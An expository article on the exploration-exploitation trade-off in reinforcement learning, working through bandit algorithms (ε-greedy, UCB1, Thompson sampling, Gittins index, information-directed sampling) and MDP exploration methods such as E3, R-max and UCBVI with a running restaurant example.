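# Exploration and exploitation in reward-maximising agents

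## What it means for an agent to explore or exploit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from a numerical reward. The agent is not shown the right action, so it tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and it explores when it takes another action it might learn from. One action can rarely do both, so every such agent needs a way to divide its time between them.

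UC Irvine's *Class 3* lecture slides include the example of choosing between two restaurants. Suppose a diner knows that six in ten meals at the first are good. She has never been to the second, and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. By the updating rule in Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, after n visits to the second restaurant, w of them good, the probability that the next will be good is (w + 1)/(n + 2). Her estimate therefore starts at 1/2, and one visit raises it to 2/3 if the meal is good or lowers it to 1/3 if it is bad.

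If she has only one evening left in town, she should go to the old place, where her chance of a good meal is 0.6 rather than 0.5. Suppose instead that she has ten evenings and tries the new place on the first. If the meal is good, she keeps going there, and otherwise she goes back to the old place. Trying the new place lowers her expected number of good meals on the first evening by 0.1. Half the time the meal is good, and her chance of a good meal on each later evening is then 2/3 instead of 0.6. Averaged over both outcomes, that is a gain of 1/30 per later evening, or 0.3 over the nine later evenings. Her expected total therefore rises from 6.0 good meals to 6.2.

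With only three later evenings the plan breaks even, and with fewer it loses. If she can change her mind again after the first trial, she does slightly better, and a trial is already worthwhile with four evenings in all. The restaurants are the same in every version of the story, so the right choice changes only because the number of remaining visits does. Kaelbling and colleagues conclude more generally that the longer the game lasts, the worse the consequences of settling too early on an inferior option, and the more the agent should explore.

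### States, rewards and returns

In most problems, unlike this one, an action changes the situation in which the agent makes its next choice. Researchers describe these problems with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a reward (a single number), and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by six things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probabilities of the next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

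The agent's policy, written π, is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets; a game of chess is an episode. The return is the total reward, often discounted, that the agent collects over an episode or a lifetime. Put together, the standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

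$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's choices. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value at γ = 0.9 and about a thousandth at γ = 0.5.

Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can be read as the probability of living another step. Suppose the diner doesn't know how long she will stay in town, and after each evening there is a chance γ of another. The expected number of later evenings is then γ/(1 − γ), which is nine at γ = 0.9 and one at γ = 0.5. Her simple plan is worthwhile only if she expects more than three later evenings, which requires γ above 0.75. Engineers often choose a discount factor for mathematical convenience, because it keeps an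 infinite sum finite, but their choice also affects how much the agent should explore.

The best policy depends heavily on how the objective weighs future rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues construct an environment with three routes out of the starting state. An agent that counts only the next five steps gets 6 from the first route and nothing from the other two. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. An agent judged on its long-run average reward should take the third.

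An agent that knew the transition and reward functions could work out its best policy without exploring, given enough computing power. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces the trade-off to the usual assumption that the agent does not know them. The agent's actions also determine which data it gets. It sees only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a program in supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples, gets the correct answer whatever it guesses. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes agents as depending crucially on exploration for informative data. Regret is the usual measure of how much reward an agent loses over a period of learning, compared with always acting optimally.

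### Which uncertainty is worth an action

A third restaurant in the diner's town has an erratic kitchen. She has eaten there a thousand times and had exactly five hundred good meals. By her rule, the chance that her next meal there will be good is 501/1002, or one half. She gives the same chance to the restaurant she has never tried, so if she considered only the odds for tonight, she would see no difference between them.

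The difference is how much a meal would change her beliefs. One good dinner raises her estimate for the untried restaurant from 0.5 to 0.67, but for the erratic one only from 0.5 to 0.5005. Her doubt about the untried place is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Her doubt about tonight's dinner at the erratic place is almost entirely aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the environment's own randomness, and a thousand more visits would not reduce it. Yang and colleagues describe methods that quantify both how much the agent still has to learn (epistemic) and how noisy the environment is (aleatoric). Only epistemic uncertainty is worth acting to reduce, because reducing it can improve later choices.

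Even when an agent can reduce its epistemic uncertainty, doing so is often not worthwhile, because information has value only if the agent can use it later. On her last evening, the diner could learn a good deal about the new restaurant but would have no chance to use it. If the old restaurant never served a bad meal, nothing she discovered about the new one could improve on it, so a visit would be pointless even with a hundred evenings left. An agent would also gain nothing if the visit left no trace in its memory or policy. In the ten-evening example, the whole benefit came from the half of the cases in which she switched restaurants. In the other half, she had a worse meal on the trial evening and returned to the old restaurant.

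The diner can count her visits, but a robot that learns from camera images almost never receives exactly the same image twice. It therefore has no n and w to look up and must estimate how much it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues compared exploration methods on common benchmarks and found that those based on uncertainty generally helped, but that uncertainty is hard to estimate well in complex environments.

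### Exploring across episodes and within them

An agent has to store information before it can use it. An agent trained over many episodes can store it in the policy that training produces and in any memory the policy has during a single run.

Across-episode exploration is variation between training runs that the training algorithm uses to find better behaviour. For example, a program learning to escape from one fixed maze runs it thousands of times. In one run it happens to turn left where it usually turns right, and it gets out sooner. The training algorithm then changes the policy to make that left turn more likely. If the left turn had led to a dead end, that run would have scored worse, and the lesson would have helped only later runs.

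Suppose someone rearranges the walls before every run, and the program has a memory. A good policy for this task first looks down the side corridors, then heads for the exit by the route it has found. This is within-episode exploration, in which the policy itself gathers information during a run in order to do better later in that run. The habit of looking carries over to the next run, but what the program learned about the old walls is useless there.

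Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning, who train agents on many related tasks so that they adapt quickly to a new one, make the same distinction in different terms. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "exploration" only for the inner loop, where the agent adapts to a particular task, and calls the search in the outer training loop "meta-exploration". Exploration in the inner loop can be far more efficient than random trial and error because the agent can use what it has learned from related tasks. For example, an agent trained on many mazes with exits on the outer wall can skip the middle when it looks for the exit in a new maze.

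Whether an agent explores within an episode depends on its training tasks. *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* observes that agents which face the same rules in every episode learn to exploit from the first step, because there is nothing new to find out. When the rules change between episodes and training is on a large enough scale, agents learn to watch what their actions do and adapt. They still lose reward for every mistake while adapting, so the paper proposes opening each episode with a fixed period of play that doesn't count towards reward.

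The two kinds of exploration stand in different relations to the objective. The return of an episode includes its later steps, so a policy that looks around early and profits afterwards can score higher on the ordinary objective, with nothing added. Across-episode exploration may lower the return of the very run in which it happens, and the benefit falls in other runs, which that return leaves out. The designer of the training algorithm therefore has to supply it by some other means. (The line blurs for an agent that keeps learning throughout a single unbroken life, where there are no resets to separate one run from the next.)

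### Three ways to get exploration

The simplest way to explore is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε, and a random action otherwise. Boltzmann exploration is a little more selective, giving each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. If the old restaurant has an estimated value of 0.6 and the new one 0.5, the diner picks the old one about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and about 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1.

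Random choice takes little computation and needs no estimate of what the agent doesn't know, but the lack of that estimate is also a weakness. The erratic restaurant and the untried one both have an estimated value of one half, so both rules visit them equally often, even though she learns almost nothing from visiting the erratic one. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) classifies exploration methods by whether they use reward and memory, and puts random selection based on estimated values among the methods without memory. Uninformative choices accumulate in large problems, and Yang and colleagues call ε-greedy inefficient there despite its popularity.

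Deliberate exploration means choosing actions for the information or novelty they are expected to bring. The most common way to produce it is an exploration bonus, an amount added to the reward or value estimate of states or actions that the agent knows little about. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a form in which the bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried the action in that state, and the agent maximises the sum of reward and bonus. The bonus is a kind of intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself, as distinct from the extrinsic reward that the designer specified for the task.

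Suppose the diner adds a bonus of 0.2/√(n + 1) to her estimate for a restaurant she has visited n times. This raises the untried restaurant to 0.7, the highest score, so she goes there. The erratic one gets less than 0.01 on top of its 0.5, so she rightly doesn't choose it. After one bad meal, the new restaurant's score is about 0.47, bonus included, and she returns to the old one. The bonus works well in these cases, but it doesn't depend on how many evenings she has left. She would therefore choose the untried restaurant even on her last evening, when she can't use what she learns there.

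The remaining way is to plan for the value of information, counting what the agent learns from each action as part of that action's value. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* includes in this category Bayes-adaptive methods, which plan over the agent's changing beliefs, and methods based on meta-learning. The diner did a small version of this when she weighed a loss of 0.1 tonight against nine later gains of 1/30. Exact planning also makes the right choice on the last evening, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

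For the diner, exploration that serves the task follows from maximising the expected number of good meals over her stay, given her beliefs. Maximising this objective sends her to the new restaurant without a bonus or a random choice. It is easy to maximise because her beliefs are simple and she has only two restaurants and ten evenings. In meta-reinforcement learning, some exploration strategy is also optimal for the ordinary objective, but *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* warns that learning a complicated strategy by maximising that objective directly can take an extreme amount of data. Bonuses are easier to maximise, but they change the agent's objective. In the benchmark comparison by Yang and colleagues, intrinsic rewards helped a great deal where the task's own rewards were sparse and delayed, but could make results worse in ordinary environments by pulling learning away from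 the task. The hard part is finding an objective that a real learner can maximise and that leads it to explore only where what it learns would help with the task.

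## Choosing among options with unknown payoffs

Statisticians call the standard form of the diner's problem the multi-armed bandit. An agent faces K slot machines, or arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of payouts. In each round it pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Pulls don't change the machines, so there are no new states to reach and no delayed consequences, and the only difficulty is deciding how much to explore. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) jokingly explain the name by saying that slot machines rob their players as surely as human bandits would. They considered clinical trials a more worthwhile application, in which each arm is a treatment of unknown efficacy and each round is a new patient.

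Write μ_i for the average payout of arm i, μ* for the average payout of the best arm, and Δ_i = μ* − μ_i for the gap between them. If N_i(T) is the number of times the agent pulls arm i in T rounds, its expected regret is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \sum_{i} \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$$

Regret is the number of times the agent pulls each worse arm, multiplied by the average reward lost per pull and added up over those arms. The average loss per round stays constant if regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly.

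### Why greed and constant randomness fail

Suppose an agent can pull one of two arms each round, and each arm pays either 1 or nothing. Arm A pays with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5. A greedy agent pulls each arm once and from then on always pulls the one with the higher average payoff. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first pull of A pays nothing and the first pull of B pays 1. A's average is then 0, and B's average can fall but never reach 0, so the agent never pulls A again. It then loses an average of 0.1 per round compared with pulling A, so the greedy agent's overall expected regret is at least 0.02 per round, or about 200 after 10,000 rounds.

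A greedy agent keeps pulling an arm that early luck has made look too good, and the further pulls correct its estimate. But if bad luck makes an arm look too poor, the agent stops pulling it and gets no evidence that would correct the mistake.

The ε-greedy rule avoids this problem because it keeps trying every arm, but its random choices also keep adding to regret. With ε = 0.1 and the same two arms, the agent picks at random in a tenth of the rounds. Half of those picks go to B, and each adds 0.1 to regret. That averages 0.005 per round, even after the agent has learned that A is better. Regret is therefore at least 50 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after a million.

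An obvious fix is to explore less over time. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), a memoir of the statistician, describes his 1952 rule for two arms. The agent pulls the arm that looks better so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it must pull the arm it has tried less. The average reward then converges to that of the better arm. Lai and Robbins point out that the best schedule for the forced pulls depends on the arms' payouts, which the agent doesn't know.

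The same problem affects ε-greedy. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if ε falls in proportion to 1/t. Their proof assumes the designer knows a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best. In their simulations of seven bandits, a well-tuned version of this rule nearly always did best, but no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong.

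### How slowly regret can grow

Lai and Robbins proved that no rule that works across the board can do better than logarithmic regret. Their lower bound is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R_T}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*} \frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{D(P_i\,\|\,P^*)}$$

Here P_i is the payout distribution of arm i and P* is that of the best arm. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly draws from the first distribution would rule out the second. For arms that pay 1 with probabilities p and q, it is

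$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The bound applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the payouts are. Without that condition, a rule that always pulls A would be a counterexample, since it has no regret when A is best.

The bound comes from comparing two worlds. In the first, B's average payoff is 0.5. In the second, it is slightly more than 0.6, which makes B the best arm. After m pulls of B, the chance that the second world produces a record typical of the first is roughly e^(−mD). Suppose the agent stops pulling B after only (1 − δ) ln T / D pulls. In the second world, it is then misled with probability about T^(−(1−δ)), in which case it misses the best arm in nearly all T rounds. The expected number of wrong pulls is therefore about T^δ, a power of T, which violates the condition. To avoid this, the agent has to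 pull B about ln T / D times, even in the first world, where B is worse.

If A has a payout probability of 0.6 and B has 0.5, D is about 0.0204. The agent needs about 49 ln T pulls of B, so its regret grows as 4.9 ln T, reaching roughly 45 at 10,000 rounds and 68 at a million. If A's probability were 0.51 instead, each pull of B would lose a tenth as much expected reward, but the agent would need about a hundred times as many pulls to tell the arms apart, so regret would eventually grow ten times as fast.

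The limit applies only after enough rounds. With a gap of 0.01, even an agent that always chose the wrong arm would lose only 100 in 10,000 rounds, whereas the formula for the limit gives about 460. Nearly equal arms are hard to tell apart, but over a short period the agent loses little by pulling the wrong one.

### Optimism and UCB1

If an agent has to err, it should overestimate arms, because pulling an overestimated arm corrects the error. Lai and Robbins used this idea to build rules that reach the lower bound they had proved. Their rules compare a plausible upper limit for each arm's average with the estimate for the current leading arm. These limits were generally hard to compute. Auer and colleagues turned the idea into a short rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound", which works for any payouts between 0 and 1.

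The agent pulls each arm once. After t rounds, it gives each arm i the score

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where x̄_i is the arm's average payout so far and n_i is the number of times the agent has pulled it. It pulls the arm with the highest score, updates the average and the counts, and repeats.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has tried A 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. A scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and B scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the agent pulls B. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the agent would pull B for 44 rounds before A's score became higher. The score of an arm the agent isn't pulling rises slowly, because ln t keeps growing while n_i stays fixed. This prevents the agent from locking in to one arm permanently, which can happen under the greedy rule.

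The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of n independent payouts between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by more than c with probability at most e^(−2nc²). Setting c to the UCB1 bonus makes this probability t^(−4), so small that such errors add only a constant to the expected number of wrong pulls over the agent's whole life. Apart from these errors, the agent can pull a worse arm only while twice its bonus exceeds its gap, which stops once n_i reaches 8 ln t / Δ_i². Auer and colleagues therefore get

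$$R_T \;\le\; 8\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{i}\Delta_i$$

This bound holds after any number of rounds, not just in the limit, but it is loose. For the arms paying 0.6 and 0.5, it allows a regret of 737 at 10,000 rounds, about sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure. The score of 1.46 for a machine that can't pay more than 1 reflects the same caution. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-Tuned, a version whose bonus depends on how much an arm's payouts vary. It did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai proved that a related class of upper-confidence rules is optimal in the limit, both for fixed payouts and on average over a prior.

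### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a randomised rule in a 1933 paper on allocating medical treatments. The agent keeps a posterior for each arm, which is a probability distribution over the arm's average payout given the results so far. The Beta distribution is convenient when payouts are 1 or 0. The agent can start with Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate is equally likely, as the diner assumed. After w successes and l failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l). In each round, the agent draws a random success rate from each arm's posterior, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and adds the result to that arm's counts of successes and failures.

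Each arm's chance of selection then equals the agent's probability that the arm is best. In the 100-round example, A has 54 successes in 90 pulls and B has 5 in 10, so their posteriors are Beta(55, 37) and Beta(6, 6). B's draw is higher about 26 per cent of the time, whereas UCB1 would always pull B given the same record.

Thompson sampling also distinguishes the diner's erratic restaurant from her untried one, which ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration can't do. If she knows that an old restaurant is good 60 per cent of the time, the untried place gets a draw above 0.6 in 40 per cent of cases. The erratic place practically never does, because its posterior, Beta(501, 501), is so narrow.

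Regret bounds for Thompson sampling took a long time to prove. For two arms, *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) gave a bound of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³ after a finite number of rounds T, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean payouts. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) showed that for payouts of 1 or 0, the rule's regret matches the Lai–Robbins rate, including the constant. Bounds with the gap in the denominator become useless as the gap shrinks, so *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a bound of order √(KT ln T) for K arms, which holds whatever the gaps are.

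### The Gittins index

UCB1 and Thompson sampling are designed to keep regret low over a long run. John Gittins solved a different problem, that of maximising expected discounted return. In principle, the agent can find the best plan by considering every possible combination of the arms' records, but ten arms with a hundred possible records each give 10^20 combinations.

Gittins showed that the agent can instead look at one arm at a time. Its index is the best ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that the agent can get by pulling the arm and stopping whenever it likes:

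$$G_i = \sup_{\tau\ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

The stopping time τ may depend on the results so far. G_i is also the guaranteed payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the arm with the option to switch to the payment at any time. The index of an arm with a known payout is that payout. According to *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021), Gittins proved that always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal among all policies.

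*Gittins Index (2019)* reproduces values from Gittins's 1979 paper for γ = 0.75, in a table that counts a uniform prior as one win and one loss. The untried restaurant has an index of 0.6211, and its chance of a good first meal is 0.5. The difference of 0.1211 is the value of the chance to learn. The old restaurant's index is 0.6, so the diner should try the new one. Her earlier plan, which allowed a single change of mind, only broke even at this discount factor. The right to leave later makes the new restaurant the better choice. After one good meal its index rises to 0.7465 and she stays. After one bad meal it drops to 0.4256 and she goes back. With one good meal and one bad, it would be 0.5760, closer to the mean of 0.5 because there is less left to learn.

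The result requires geometric discounting that continues without a fixed end, and *Gittins Allocation Indices* states that the method applies only under the discounted criterion. The agent must pull one arm at a time, and an arm must change only when the agent pulls it. The arms must also be independent, so that pulling one gives no information about the others. If two restaurants share a chef, a meal at one is evidence about the other, and the theorem no longer applies. The payout processes don't have to be simple. El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, gave a constructive proof that also covers arms whose next reward depends on their whole history.

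Even when every condition holds, optimal behaviour under discounting can mean settling permanently on a worse arm. If the diner's first meal at the new restaurant is bad, she never returns, because the old restaurant's index never changes. There is an 8 per cent chance that the new restaurant is better than 0.6 and still serves her a bad first meal. In that case, her undiscounted regret grows linearly forever. Her choice is still optimal under her own objective, because at γ = 0.75 the distant meals she gives up count for almost nothing.

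### Paying for information at the best rate

UCB1 and Thompson sampling share a limitation that appears when arms carry information about each other. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) illustrates it with a deliberately artificial problem. One of 100 ordinary arms always pays 1, the others always pay nothing, and the agent doesn't know which arm is the winner. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm. If arm 20 is the winner, the extra arm pays 1/40.

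The extra arm's reward is never more than a half, so it can't be the best arm. Neither Thompson sampling nor an upper-confidence rule that accounts for what the agent knows ever picks it. Both test the ordinary arms one by one and waste 49.5 pulls on average. A single pull of the extra arm would identify the best arm while giving up less than 1 unit of reward.

Information-directed sampling, or IDS, is Russo and Van Roy's way of giving credit for such information. In each round the agent considers every way of randomising over its actions and chooses the distribution π that minimises

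$$\Psi_t(\pi) = \frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}$$

The numerator is the square of the expected regret in this round. The denominator is the expected information gain, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which action is best. At the start of the example, pulling an ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields 0.056 units of information (using natural logarithms), a ratio of about 17.5. The extra arm has an expected regret of 0.97 and yields 4.6 units, a ratio of about 0.2, so IDS pulls it first.

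The ratio gives a bound on total regret. If it never exceeds some number λ, each round's squared regret is at most λ times the information gained in that round. The agent can't gain more information in total than its initial uncertainty H about the best action, so its total regret over T rounds is at most √(λHT). Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most K/2 when payouts lie within a range of 1.

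Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best, not all information about the environment. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can show a customer any selection of products. Showing all of them is always best, because the customer then picks her favourite, and learning more about her tastes could not improve on that. An agent that valued all information about her tastes might still hide her favourite to find out which product she likes second best.

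Looking only one step ahead for useful information can also cause the opposite problem, too little exploration. Suppose one arm pays with a known probability of 1/2, while another pays with probability 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent gives the better case a chance of 1/4. One success on the uncertain arm raises its expected payout only to 1/2, so no single result would make the agent prefer it. The knowledge-gradient rule values an observation by how much it improves the next decision, so it assigns no value to trying the uncertain arm and never tries it. Several successes together would change the decision, so IDS keeps some probability on the uncertain arm. It has to randomise here because choosing the known arm with certainty would leave the agent's beliefs unchanged, and it would make the same choice forever.

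### Assumptions, guarantees and measured regret

| Rule | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, fixed ε | Fixed payout distributions | Regret that grows linearly |
| ε-greedy, ε falling as 1/t | Payouts between 0 and 1, and a known lower bound on the smallest gap | Logarithmic regret |
| UCB1 | Payouts between 0 and 1 | Logarithmic regret after any number of rounds, with a constant at least 16 times the best possible |
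| Thompson sampling | A prior for each arm | The Lai–Robbins rate for payouts of 1 or 0 |
| Gittins index | A correct prior, geometric discounting, and independent arms that change only when pulled | The highest possible expected discounted reward |
| IDS | A correct prior, including how the arms are related | Regret of at most √(KHT/2), averaged over the prior |

The bounds for UCB1 and the Lai–Robbins result for Thompson sampling hold for each fixed set of payouts, whereas the IDS bound averages over the environments in the agent's prior. The IDS bound therefore guarantees little about an environment to which the prior wrongly gives almost no weight. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, made no statistical assumptions about how the payouts arise.

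Regret can differ greatly between algorithms even on simple bandits. Russo and Van Roy simulated ten independent arms that paid 1 or 0 over 1,000 rounds, with success rates drawn uniformly. Average regret was 18.0 for IDS, 28.1 for Thompson sampling, 36.3 for UCB-Tuned and 130.7 for UCB1. The knowledge-gradient rule averaged 51.0 but varied very widely, because it sometimes found the best arm at once and sometimes never found it. With normally distributed payouts, an upper-confidence rule tuned to that problem did better than a variant of IDS, averaging 53.8 against 58.4. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues also used ten arms and 1,000 rounds in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (2026). They found that Boltzmann exploration based on posterior means had higher regret than either UCB or Thompson sampling.

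IDS needs more computation than Thompson sampling. With ten arms, Russo and Van Roy's program took about a hundredth of a second per decision, roughly 400 times as long. They left open whether IDS reaches the Lai–Robbins bound. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later proved that a modified version attains the best possible rate in the limit.

UCB1, Thompson sampling and IDS, like the diner's exploration bonus, don't account for how many rounds remain. A Bayes-optimal plan would, but Russo and Van Roy note that even storing such a plan is generally infeasible.

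## Exploring when reward lies many steps away

A bandit agent can pull any arm at any step. In an MDP, an agent may have to pass through many states before it can try the action it needs to learn about, and one wrong choice on the way can keep it from getting there.

Suppose an agent starts at the first of 20 positions in a chain. Each position has two buttons. One moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An episode lasts 20 presses, and the only reward is 1 for pressing the forward button at all 20 positions, so exactly one sequence of presses earns it.

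An agent that presses at random finds this sequence once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 episodes on average. After that many episodes, it still has a 37 per cent chance of never having found the reward. Each extra position doubles the expected wait, so a chain of 50 would take about a quadrillion episodes. Until the first success, every episode has a return of 0, whether the agent went wrong on the first press or the last.

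The agent could do far better by using what it observes besides reward. A single press shows which button is correct at that position. If the agent remembered the correct buttons and used them to reach the first position where it didn't know which to press, it would fail at most 20 times.

### Deep exploration

Deep exploration means taking several uninformative steps to reach an informative one. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a boat on an N-by-N grid. The boat starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. It reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time, and each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The chest is equally likely to hold treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1.

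An agent that maximises expected reward in the current episode avoids the chest, because the chest is worth 0 on average and reaching it reduces the agent's reward. An agent that gives up reward only for immediate information does no better. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first state, going right there again teaches it nothing and still loses a little reward. Osband and colleagues conclude that neither agent can be expected to ever learn the best policy. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise needs at most N episodes to learn it.

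Random moves eventually reach the chest, but the expected time grows as 2^N. The ε-greedy rule can be worse than pure chance because its greedy choices lead away from the chest. With ε = 0.1, the agent chooses the move with the lower estimated value only 5 per cent of the time. The chance of ten such moves in a row is about one in ten trillion, compared with one in 1,024 for an agent that acts entirely at random.

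### Planning to reach the unknown

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), the first algorithm that provably learns near-optimal behaviour in a general MDP in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least. Once it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately, it marks the state as known.

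When the agent is in a known state, it builds a model that merges all the unknown states into one. It then computes two plans. The first maximises reward within the known states. The second maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps, regardless of the task's reward. The agent follows the first plan if its return is close enough to the best possible, and otherwise follows the second.

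Kearns and Singh proved that the agent can always either earn a near-optimal return within the states it knows or have a good chance of reaching an unknown one. Suppose a run of T steps returns at most 1, and the agent accepts an expected return up to 0.1 below the optimum. If no plan confined to known states comes that close, runs of the optimal policy that leave those states must contribute at least 0.1 to its expected return. Since each run returns at most 1, at least a tenth of the optimal policy's runs must leave the known states. The agent can therefore use its model to compute a plan that reaches an unknown state at least that often. Because the number of states is finite, exploration eventually stops.

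*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaced the two plans with one. Its agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough gives the maximum possible reward and leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum forever. It computes the best T-step plan for this over-optimistic model, follows it, and plans again whenever it learns enough about another action. By following the plan, the agent either gets nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of learning something, and it doesn't have to decide which it is doing. Brafman and Tennenholtz wanted to avoid that decision in games, where an opponent may be able to block a plan to explore.

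Researchers had used optimism before, but without a proof that it worked. Kaelbling and colleagues' 1996 survey discussed it under the heading "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

One try of each button is enough on the 20-step chain, because nothing there is random. R-max then fails at most 20 times, since each failed episode includes the first press of a wrong button. The general guarantee is much weaker. For 20 states, a planning horizon of 20 steps and a permitted error of 0.01 in average reward, the formula in the proof gives about 4 × 10^15 tries of each action. This bound grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but for this small chain it far exceeds the million or so episodes that random pressing takes. The E3 and R-max guarantees are most useful where the agent can undo every mistake and get back to any state.

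### A bonus that travels backwards

E3 and R-max treat each action as either known or unknown. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used confidence bounds instead, so that optimism fades gradually as data comes in. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for each action and follows the policy that would do best if the most favourable of them were true. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is of order

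$$D S \sqrt{A T}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. D is the diameter of the MDP, the average number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best route. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT). UCRL2 is therefore within a factor of about √(DS) of the best possible.

Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, closed most of this gap for tasks with episodes of fixed length H. Before each episode, their algorithm, UCBVI, estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first and computes

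$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') + b(s,a)\right\}, \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a)$$

Here P̂ is the estimated transition function and b is the exploration bonus. (The full version also prevents Q from rising from one episode to the next.) During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state. The simpler of two bonuses is

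$$b(s,a) = \frac{7HL}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{5SAT}{\delta}$$

where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails.

The bonus shrinks with the square root of the count, as in UCB1, but UCB1 adds it only to the arm being evaluated. In UCBVI, V_{h+1} includes the bonuses for later steps. A large bonus at position 20 therefore raises the value of the correct button at position 19, which raises the value of the one at position 18, and so on back to the start. This gives the agent a reason to walk through 19 familiar positions to reach one it knows little about.

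With this bonus, regret is of order H√(SAT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Azar and colleagues reduced it to √(HSAT) with a second bonus based on how much the estimated value varies between possible next states. After enough steps, this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

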